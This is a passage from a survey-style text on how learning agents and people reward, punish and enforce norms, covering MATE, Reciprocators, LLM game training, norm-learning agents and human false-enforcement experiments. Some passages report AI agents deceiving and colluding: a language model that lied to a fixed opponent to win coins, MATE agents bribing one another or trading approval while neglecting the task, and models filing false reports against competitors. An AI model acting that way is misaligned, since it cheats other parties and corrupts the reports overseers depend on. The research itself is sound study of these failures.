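Phan and colleagues designed their method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), to let recipients object. After every move, agents exchange tokens in two phases.

In the request phase, an agent checks whether things are going at least as well as it expected:

reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation) ≥ 0

V is the agent's own estimate of its future reward, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the condition holds, the agent sends all its neighbours a token worth x as a kind of thank-you.

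In the response phase, each neighbour adds x to its own reward and does the same check. It sends back +x if the check passes and −x, a fine, if it fails. The first agent then learns from the sum of its own reward, the largest token it received as thanks, and the lowest response to its own token. Because only the lowest response counts, one neighbour's objection has its full effect even if most neighbours approve.

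This example has two Coins players, Red and Blue, with tokens worth 1, and leaves out expectations about the future. If Red takes Blue's coin, Red gains 1, Blue loses 2, and Red sends Blue a token. Blue is still at −1 after the token, so it fines Red 1, which leaves Red with 0. If Red takes its own coin, Blue loses nothing. Each player then sends the other a token as thanks and accepts the one it receives, so Red gets 1 for the coin, 1 for Blue's token and 1 for Blue's acceptance, a total of 3.

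MATE produced the most cooperation of the methods tested in Coins. In Harvest with 12 agents, groups using the other methods improved at first, then declined as agents increasingly disabled one another to get at the apples. MATE groups held steady. With six agents, there was less competition for apples and MATE had little advantage.

The researchers also made communication unreliable. In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with nearby agents, cooperation barely changed when up to 40% of messages failed at each stage, but it fell sharply at 80%. In four-player Coins, where every agent communicates with every other, a failure rate of 10% was already harmful. An agent that ignored the protocol also reduced cooperation in Coins, but made no difference in Harvest.

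MATE was much more sensitive to the size of the token. In the example, Blue's check at x = 2 comes to −2 + 2 = 0, which passes, so Blue approves the theft. In four-player Coins with tokens worth more than 1, one agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move away and leave it the coins. In Harvest, when tokens were worth 4, most agents neglected apples because they could earn more by thanking each other for doing nothing. This was a very simple form of collusion, and the agents' high approval of each other would have misled anyone using it to judge whether the orchard was well run.

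An agent using MATE can detect how its own situation has changed but not who is responsible, so it thanks all its neighbours equally. Only the neighbours' responses assign blame accurately, and they stop doing so when the token is large enough to offset the harm they would otherwise penalise. *MEDIATE*, a 2024 extension of the method, is meant to remove the need to choose the token's value in advance.

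### Keeping a balance

Another way to resist exploitation is to return good and bad treatment in kind. The best-known strategy of this type is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It is easy to apply when moves carry labels such as "cooperate" and "defect", but harder in a game like Coins, where a step to the left could be either.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, replace the labels with a running balance. They criticise the measure used by Jaques and colleagues because it registers that behaviour changed, but not how. Their agents, called Reciprocators, measure influence in expected reward instead. The other player's influence on a Reciprocator is the difference between the reward the Reciprocator now expects and what it would expect on average, given how the other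 player usually behaves. The balance and the extra reward are

new balance = old balance + (other's influence on me) − (my influence on other)

extra reward = old balance × (my influence on other)

Suppose the other player makes a move that leaves a Reciprocator 1 point worse off than that player's usual behaviour would. The balance falls from 0 to −1. The Reciprocator then gets an extra reward of (−1) × (−1) = 1 for taking 1 point from the other player, and −1 for giving that player 1 point. After one retaliation the balance returns to 0, so the Reciprocator no longer has an incentive to punish. Reciprocators reward and punish through ordinary moves in the game, so they need no special channel for payments or fines.

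In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners scored −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, it scored −1.06 and the Reciprocator scored −1.03, so the Reciprocator had led a selfish partner to cooperate. The most aggressive opponent, an agent trained on thousands of simulated learning runs, scored −0.65 against ordinary learners, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, however, the scores were nearly even, at −0.98 and −1.06.

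However, the balance measures influence against the other player's usual behaviour, so once a partner cooperates reliably, its cooperation no longer counts as a favour. In longer simulated games, Reciprocators then began to exploit their partners. The partners defected more, the balance started changing again, cooperation returned, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues also let every agent see the whole game, including everyone's actions and rewards, which is far more than most approvers can see.

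### Language models trained on their own score

The agents described so far are small networks trained only on the game they play. Those in the MATE experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units each. Language models have already learned a great deal about human cooperation, so one might expect them to be less likely to fall into mutual defection.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by standard reinforcement learning on three two-player games. Each model was rewarded only for its own points, with no reward for approval. In the prisoner's dilemma, which was disguised by calling the moves A and B, all the models at first scored above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. They also ended up playing greedily in the other two games.

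In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide 10 coins each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 points apiece to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

The best plan is for both players to be honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all 10 coins. One player then gets 100 points each round, so each averages 50. If both always ask for all 10 coins, they get 5 each, which are worth 50 points half the time and 5 points the other half, for an average of 27.5. The models trained in the standard way scored exactly 27.5. They told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

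The researchers also trained a model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit its opponent. In some rounds it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have made the coins worth more to it, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, had a similar result. In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, a listener that gained nothing from a message could learn to ignore it, but GPT-OSS-120B was not learning, so the lies kept working.

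To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method for small networks from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. The new method uses

own advantage + β × (own recent advantages) × (other player's advantage)

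with recent rounds counting most. If the agent has been doing well, training strengthens actions that also benefit the other player. If it has been doing badly, training weakens them. As with Reciprocators, how one player treats the other depends on how things have gone so far.

Models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy players, they scored 26.2 and their opponents scored 30.0, whereas models trained to maximise the joint score got 17.5 and the greedy players got 50.6. When a new model trained against a fixed copy of one of these reciprocal models, it learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

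Two of the eight training runs with this method still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model family, Olmo, broke down. The successful models also took some advantage of partners who always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to the partners' 37.1.

### Help that nobody sees

To reciprocate, a player needs some evidence of what the other player did. Trust-and-Split provides it by revealing both hands and both requests after every round. But people often benefit from help they never notice, as when a neighbour leaves the parking space in front of their house free.

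*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a game built around this problem. Two agents each have a locked door, and there is only one key. An agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To get the larger reward, whoever uses the key first must put it down for the other. Agents see only the nine squares around them, so one that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there or nobody had picked it up yet. The game is called the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

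An agent in this game has no use for the key once its door is open, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, it has no incentive to be selfish. Yet with every algorithm the researchers first tested, including several designed for teamwork, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some learned to open their own door and keep the key. Others almost stopped dropping the key and did badly even at opening their own doors. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key did not solve the problem.

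Telling each agent what it had just done helped those using the policy gradient, a simple learning method. They could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier, and they succeeded far more often than random agents, though their success rate fluctuated widely. The more elaborate algorithms still failed.

Peer rewards would work poorly in this game. A Reciprocator needs to know what the other player did before it can adjust the balance, and an agent using MATE could at best reward whoever was nearby when it found the key. The agents could learn to help without peer rewards because the environment rewarded them for the result. Malenfant and Richards made that learning steadier by adding a correction to the policy gradient. An agent can calculate this correction from its own policy alone, provided it knows in advance which part of its reward is shared.

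## Learning agents that adopt their group's disapprovals

MATE agents and Reciprocators punish others for making them worse off. People also punish conduct that hasn't harmed them, because their group disapproves of it. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave artificial agents a similar motive in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In their Classifier Norm Model, developed at DeepMind, each agent learns what its group tends to punish, without being told which behaviour is wrong, and gets a bonus for punishing the same things.

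### Learning what the group punishes

The agents move around a two-dimensional world and can fire a beam at another agent within about three squares. The first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark. A second hit before the mark fades takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Whenever an agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval.

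These sanctions are public. Every agent receives a record of each time an agent could have fired its beam, including what that agent saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a database, available to every car, of which cars had honked at which others and what the other cars were doing. The agents never see one another's rewards.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network separate from its policy. The input is the image c that the agent with the beam saw just before it decided, and the output Ψ(c) is the estimated probability that it would fire. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

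loss = −average of [z × ln Ψ(c) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held fire. When the agent fires, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier's probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

In practice, the researchers averaged the loss separately over shots and non-shots and weighted the two averages equally, so that the many non-shots didn't outweigh the few shots. This also puts Ψ above 0.5 for anyone the group punishes more often than average, even if the group usually leaves them alone. Suppose agents encounter grey and red players equally often and, more or less by chance, fire at 6% of the greys and 4% of the reds. A well-trained classifier would give greys 0.55 and reds 0.44.

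### A bonus for joining in

The classifier's output determines an extra reward for firing:

- +α if Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if Ψ(c) is below 0.5

An agent that holds fire receives neither a bonus nor a penalty. In the main experiments the penalty β was twice the bonus α, so agents could not profit by shooting everybody. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, an agent that fired equally often at greys and reds would lose 0.1 per shot on average, while one that fired only at greys would gain 0.2 per shot. The accidental difference of two percentage points now gives agents a reason to shoot greys and spare reds, and as they do so, the difference grows in the next records.

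Agents learn to obey without any bonus for obeying, because a first hit freezes them so they cannot eat, and a second takes 10 points. Once most of the group fires at grey agents, each agent learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid being grey.

A Classifier Norm Model agent gets its bonus for agreeing with the group, whether or not the group's rule benefits anyone, whereas the judges in LR2 learned from their own payoffs.

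### Planting berries and cleaning rivers

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. Berries grow back faster when more of the field is their colour, so a single-colour field produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 points for a green one. The group therefore has to agree on a colour, and some agents have to spend time planting it instead of eating.

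Agents can tell by colour who has been planting. A successful planter takes on the colour it planted, and may turn grey again when it eats. A grey agent is therefore probably a free rider, one that benefits from the harvest without helping to produce it.

In an early version of the game, this visible evidence led to approval seeking. When the field was nearly all one colour, there was little left to plant, so even agents that had done their share turned grey and risked punishment. They learned to recolour berries quickly to avoid being mistaken for free riders. The researchers stopped this by making an agent's colour last longer as the field became more uniform.

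The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, is a version of the river and orchard with two types of pollution. The more the amounts of the two types differ, the faster apples grow. Cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning at all, so the agents need to concentrate on one.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with similar learners that had no incentive to follow the group. In the berry game, groups with the incentive earned more points, and the most common colour made up more than half their field on average. In the cleaning game, groups with the incentive concentrated on one type of pollution and also earned more. The scores included the points agents lost to punishment and left out the bonus for punishing correctly, so the improvement came from real cooperation.

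The groups fired about as often as the other learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so they did not achieve this by punishing less. But they chose different targets. In the berry game, they were more likely to punish free riders and agents that planted the second most common colour than agents that planted the dominant colour.

### How a group ends up planting blue

Some groups settled on planting blue berries, even though every agent gets just 1 point for a blue berry. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to a bandwagon effect. Agents act almost at random at the start of training, and in some groups they happen to plant more blue and punish free riders. The classifiers learn to mark blue planters as approved, the bonus strengthens the pattern, and the group becomes stuck with it.

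As a rough calculation, suppose a field of one colour yields 300 berries in the time an even mix yields 100, and each half of the group eats half the berries.

| Field | Points for agents that prefer red | Points for agents that prefer green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 67 | 67 | 133 |
| All blue | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| All red | 300 | 150 | 450 |

Agreeing on blue is much better than failing to agree, which helps explain why the groups did well on average despite some poor choices. But switching from blue to red would double the points of half the agents, and switching to green would double the points of the other half, without taking points from anyone in either case.

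In this simple form of norm capture, the agents keep planting blue because each of them faces the group alone. An agent that plants red in a blue field turns red, which makes it a target. Its few red berries also grow slowly, and the group would have to go through a period of mixed fields and poor harvests before it benefited from planting red.

Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million training steps. Over the next 400 million, a few groups shifted slightly and one returned to free riding. The bluest fields drifted a little, which the researchers suggest may be because no agent prefers blue. They also say that in some games the model might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

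### Three changes to the design

In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 to 100 million steps. The researchers also tested letting them keep learning in the cleaning game, running this and each of the other changes ten times. The group's score rose sharply at first and then quickly fell.

They could not establish why, but they suggest two explanations. Agents that have just started to cooperate may still get hit by stray shots, so the classifiers learn to label cooperators as deserving punishment. Or, once an offence has almost disappeared, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop labelling it as an offence. A similar lack of examples may explain why LIO's apple picker began to reward cleaning that missed the waste.

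Freezing the classifiers protects both useful and bad rules. In a group that has settled on blue, the agents can still change how they plant and whom they shoot, but the bonus keeps rewarding them for enforcing the old rule.

The second change made sanctions private, so each agent learned only from those it saw firsthand. The groups still did better than learners without the model, but worse than with public sanctions. Agents had fewer examples to learn from, which may have left them with a less accurate idea of the rule. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes the related point that, among people, a sanction affects its target and also shows everyone who sees or hears about it what the group considers normal.

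Finally, the researchers set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now profit by shooting a blameless rival if that won it one more apple. Scores fell slightly but remained higher than without the model.

### When a pointless rule is useful

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where adding an arbitrary rule helped a group, although the blue groups might suggest that a group is always better off without such rules.

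Their agents look for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. There are plenty for everyone, but the pink ones are poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a pink berry, the berries it eats start to yield only 1 point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

The researchers compared three sets of rules:

1. No berry is forbidden.
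2. The poisonous berry is forbidden.
3. The poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both forbidden.

When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it cannot see the change itself. Any agent can punish another by giving up 20 points to take 35 from the target. If the target has broken a rule, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group as a whole still loses 20.

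Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode. Populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents under either set of rules learned to avoid it, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. These populations ended up with more points than those without rules, even after losing points to punishment.

The researchers trained 15 populations with one rule and 15 with two, and divided training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, the populations with the extra, pointless rule earned significantly more (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

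Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents first have to become good at punishing, which involves recognising an offender, chasing it and hitting it. These skills are the same whichever rule the offender broke, and a second rule creates more offenders to practise on. Once punishment is swift and reliable, agents quickly learn which berries to avoid. Later in training, agents with two forbidden kinds of berry ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

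To check this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong with one rule (−0.79) but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.39, p = 0.15).

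The researchers chose the rules and rewarded agents generously for enforcing them, so the experiment does not show how a pointless rule would arise or why anyone would bother to punish. The pointless rule also gave no significant advantage in the last four periods, when agents already knew how to punish, so it may no longer be useful to a group that has reached that stage.

An arbitrary norm can still be useful. The ban on a harmless berry took away one food out of 24 and made the important ban easier to learn. The blue norm was harmful because a field can have only one dominant colour, so choosing blue meant giving up red and green. Judging an arbitrary rule requires asking what the group would do without it. Köster and colleagues also mention an earlier simulation in which pointless rules helped individuals work out whether their society enforced its rules.

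The reward lost through enforcement also matters. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared learning agents that punished their own partners with agents that punished on behalf of others, as in the berry games. Punishing on behalf of others produced more cooperation but left the population with significantly less reward, so a group can cooperate more and still be worse off.

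### Language models as newcomers

Later researchers tried making the rules easier to find. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi et al., 2024) added an "altar" to the agents' world, an object that encodes what the group punishes. The same year, *Normative Modules* gave language-model agents a component for working out which source of rules their group treated as authoritative. Agents with the component identified that source faster.

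Language models already know a lot about human customs, so a fair test needs rules that are new to them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented rules, such as queueing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents, each with its own errands. Whenever anyone breaks the hidden rule, a red X visible to everyone appears on them. The newcomer must then complete new errands without breaking the rule.

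| Newcomer | Errands completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule (25 rules) | 88.0% |

The fourth row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a rule it knew. Its main difficulty was learning the rule from other agents' behaviour. The models' beliefs improved most after they were punished themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly, so they made little use of the fact that sanctions were public. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it must keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without punishment, but dropped the belief only when it received an X itself.

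Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Training raised its success on unfamiliar rules only from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Newcomers can also mistake a habit for a rule. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues had a small language model join two others to discuss exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. It did better when an added component edited its messages to fit in.

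The researchers then gave the established members personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those best at following the real rule copied the most quirks. They copied long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, even when messages were limited to 200 words. Both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half with the strongest model the researchers used for editing. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying has a downside.

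If later newcomers learned from these imitators, one member's quirk could spread to the whole group without any punishment. The problem may be smaller when sanctions are clear, as when a red X identifies the offending act. A refusal to answer is less clear because it could be a response to anything in the message. Li and colleagues gave all the established agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had mastered. It still scored 100% on six of them and never mistook the habit for the rule.

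Language models may also abuse the power to enforce rules. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that some models filed false reports against competitors that had followed the rules.

In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), Muralidharan, Kwak and An studied groups in which nobody supplied a rule. Twelve language-model agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent had 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each point in the pot returned only 0.4 points to the agent that gave it, but 1.6 to the group as a whole. In some versions, agents rated one another after each round, and the ratings affected who played with whom.

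The ratings were reasonably accurate. Agents that gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings and had fewer chances to form groups later, but they corrected their behaviour only slightly in response. Discussion before each round produced an additional correction more than five times as large. The researchers tested small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. The agents did not train on their ratings, so they were under far less pressure to win approval than the agents in the berry games.

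Muralidharan and colleagues also privately asked agents what others typically gave and what people ought to give. Asking alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model. Over the 20 rounds, agents came to agree on both questions, but more closely on what others did than on what was right. This difference would not have shown up in a record of behaviour alone. It also matters among people, who sometimes enforce rules they privately reject.

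## People who enforce rules they do not believe in

A group can keep a rule that most of its members dislike if they hide their opinions from one another. For example, a 1993 study found that college students were privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people reject a rule but each assumes that the others accept it. The illusion is fragile on its own, as in Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", where one child's reaction ends it.

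The rule is much harder to get rid of if people punish those who break it. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest why even people who dislike a rule might punish others for breaking it. Someone who obeys only to win approval worries that others can tell. Criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to look sincere, but it also adds to the pressure that made the critic obey.

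### Five believers among a thousand

Centola and colleagues tested whether this motive could spread a rule through a population that didn't want it. Their simulation places 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always obey the rule. The rest are doubters, who would rather not. Each doubter has a conviction S, drawn at random between 0 and 0.38, which measures how firmly it opposes the rule. Agents can also put pressure on their neighbours, either to obey or to disobey:

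pressure = (neighbours demanding obedience − neighbours demanding disobedience) / all neighbours

A doubter obeys if the pressure is greater than S. If the pressure is greater than S + 0.125, it also starts demanding obedience from others, which the researchers call false enforcement. The extra 0.125 represents the effort of enforcing. The table shows the results for a doubter with eight neighbours, none of whom demand disobedience.

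| Neighbours demanding obedience | Doubters who obey | Doubters who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

Believers instead enforce a rule because they want others to obey it, so they apply pressure only when more than an eighth of their neighbours are disobeying.

At the start, everyone acts on their own beliefs and nobody enforces the rule. Suppose three believers stand in a column, surrounded by doubters. The believers see disobedience and start to enforce the rule. The doubters to the left and right of the middle believer each have all three believers as neighbours, so each has about a two-thirds chance of becoming an enforcer. If both do, the four doubters beside the top and bottom believers have three enforcing neighbours each, and the rule can spread outward in the same way. Once all their neighbours obey, the believers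 stop enforcing, and the doubters keep the rule going.

In the simulations, five believers placed together were enough to start a cascade that spread to almost all of the other 995 agents. When the five were scattered at random, they usually failed to start one, because a doubter with one enforcing neighbour may obey but never enforces. Adding an equal number of fanatical opponents did not stop the cascades. In a version where agents sometimes acted at random, cascades could start without any believers.

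### Why it matters who can see whom

When every agent could see the whole population, five believers had no effect. They made up 0.5% of the agents each doubter saw, far below the 12.5% needed to turn even the weakest doubter into an enforcer. Believers had little influence in this version until they made up about a third of the population.

Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. A doubter standing next to three believers sees a neighbourhood where the rule looks popular and cannot tell how unusual that neighbourhood is. Links to distant parts of the grid correct this impression. When the researchers replaced more than 1% of local ties with random ones, cascades became smaller and rarer. Above 10%, cascades stopped.

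A wider view prevents a cascade but may not reverse one. If everybody is already enforcing the rule, an agent that can see the whole population sees only support for it, and gains nothing by being the first to stop. The agents would need to see one another's private beliefs. Close contact, which the model leaves out, can help people do this. Centola and colleagues mention a study of five vegetarian student houses. Residents judged one another's real views more accurately in houses that encouraged close friendships, because friends admitted to eating meat.

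In the model, sincere support for a rule can also weaken its enforcement. In one experiment, doubters who had enforced the rule for a long time came to believe in it. By step 80, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the rule, but enforcement collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population was disobeying. The converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, and their new belief was too weak to make them keep enforcing the rule, so the remaining doubters were no longer under pressure to comply.

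That result depends heavily on the assumption that converts stop enforcing. The simulation also assumes that doubters enforce rules to look sincere, so it shows what would happen if they did, but not whether they do.

### Wine, vinegar and a nonsense essay

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) looked for people who enforce norms they do not believe in. In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three non-alcoholic wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and C contained added vinegar. Before rating the wines, the students saw ratings from four other tasters, whom the computer had invented. All four praised A, and on average they rated B lower than C. After the student's turn, a fifth invented taster disagreed with the other four and gave A and B the same high grade.

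The students then graded the other tasters' ability. Half believed the group would see their grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous. Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 had gone along with the group and rated B below A. Among these 27, those who graded in public rated the four conformists above the dissenter, while those who graded in private rated the dissenter higher. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions. The difference between public and private grading was statistically significant (p < 0.03).

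Some of the 27 may have been sincere. Eleven students rated B above A, against the group's opinion, so people evidently tasted differences that weren't there. But sincere conformists would have had no reason to change their grades when grading in private.

The second experiment used an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to a Harvard professor and showed it to 76 students. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where a D is 1 and an A is 4. Those who first saw four invented readers praise it gave it an average of 2.73. Again, the students who had praised the essay marked down a lone critic when they graded publicly. When they graded privately, this time they rated the critic and the conformists about equally.

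A third experiment tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Forty-five students read the same essay and learned that someone called A had praised it in a group discussion. Some learned that A had then given a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 for competence and a critic 3. Others learned that A had given both of them 5. On average, students who saw the unequal ratings guessed that A's private opinion of the essay was 7.7 out of 10, while those who saw the equal ratings guessed 6.3.

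This may not work as well outside the laboratory. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) points out that people often suspect an enforcer of having something to hide. It argues that people rarely have a mandate to enforce a norm, so many norms may get too little enforcement. In the third experiment, A had a mandate because the organisers had asked everyone to grade everyone else. Someone who volunteers the same criticism might arouse more suspicion.

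False enforcement also seems to require some doubt about the facts. In a pilot with 18 students, the students disagreed with the invented tasters who praised the vinegary wine. Participants also gave up nothing by grading, and Willer and colleagues expect that people would do less false enforcement if they had to give something up.

### Paying to enforce a wasteful rule

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) charged students for punishing each other. They divided 232 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, students received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a shared pot. In the harmful version of the game, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to every member, so the group got back 0.8 units per unit contributed. In the neutral version, the group got back what it put in. Students had no good reason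 to contribute in either version, because the giver lost money and the group gained nothing.

Some groups could also fine their members. A fine took 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the target.

| Game | Average contribution without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Students who gave more than their groupmates issued most of the fines, and those who gave less received most of them. In the harmful game, the additional contributions left each student 10.8 units poorer by the end. The fines probably did more damage. Groups issued an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds, and each point destroyed 4 units in total, or about 39 units per student. A few very punitive groups raised the average number of points, and the median group issued only 12.

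The punishers may have believed in the rule. Most said they were trying to make things fair or to increase contributions, and contributing does benefit the other three members at the giver's expense. In a second experiment, 115 students judged how appropriate each contribution was, and more than half called giving nothing "very inappropriate". But these students earned money for matching the most common answer, so they were reporting what they thought others believed, and a group suffering from pluralistic ignorance would have answered the same way. Punishment may also have taught people the rule, since students who saw the record of a more punitive group more strongly condemned giving nothing.

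Rewards can have the same effect as fines. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found that people also made more wasteful contributions when they could reward one another.

### Punishing the generous

People sometimes punish others for doing what the group needs. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in which contributing helped the group. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each member therefore ended the round with 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs, and 32 if everyone contributed everything. The groups played ten rounds with fines and ten without, at the same prices as in the study by Abbink and colleagues.

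The researchers use the term "antisocial punishment" for fining a member who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, but in some others, including Muscat and Athens, people punished these members about as harshly as those who contributed less. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
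|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines increased contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed when fines were possible (a rank correlation of −0.90). A low contributor has little reason to give more if generous people get fined as well.

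Revenge probably explains part of this. With all the cities pooled, students who had received fines in one round issued more antisocial fines in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people resent do-gooders who make them look bad, or dislike anyone who departs from the group's norm. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. The study had one group of students per city, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

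These students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, and they all stood to gain from higher contributions, but they still did not punish the right people.

### A drive for approval

The students in the wine experiment were strangers with little to gain from impressing one another. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, proposed in 2025 that people care about approval for its own sake. In his view, the brain learns by reinforcement from innate rewards, such as food when hungry. He thinks another of these rewards is the pleasant feeling we get when people we like or admire seem to feel good about us, and that their disapproval feels bad in the same way. He calls this "Approval Reward", a signal inside the brain of the person who receives the praise.

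Byrnes argues that this drive leads people to seek status, because it feels good when others admire them. It also leads them to follow norms, because they want those they admire to associate them with admirable things. This would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. People enforce norms for the same reason. If my friends value honesty, they will associate me with honesty when they see me criticise a liar.

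He also thinks that imagining approval gives people a weaker version of the same reward. If so, people could take pride in obeying a rule when nobody is watching, and what Adam Smith called the love of praiseworthiness could grow out of the love of praise.

One reader objected that the drive for approval could keep enforcement going but could not start it. Being honest and punishing liars are different acts, and punishing liars makes me look honest only if people already know that those who value honesty punish liars. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would have a reason to expect approval for it, so nobody would start. Harm to a victim can't always be what starts enforcement, because people also punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes.

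Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. First, people come into conflict for reasons unrelated to approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy, gets angry and may punish her. Second, everyone who grows up around such quarrels learns that anger at a person usually means dislike of what that person is doing. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans, and Ella wears skinny ones. If Carol mocks Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol loves baggy jeans too, and expecting this feels good to Carol.

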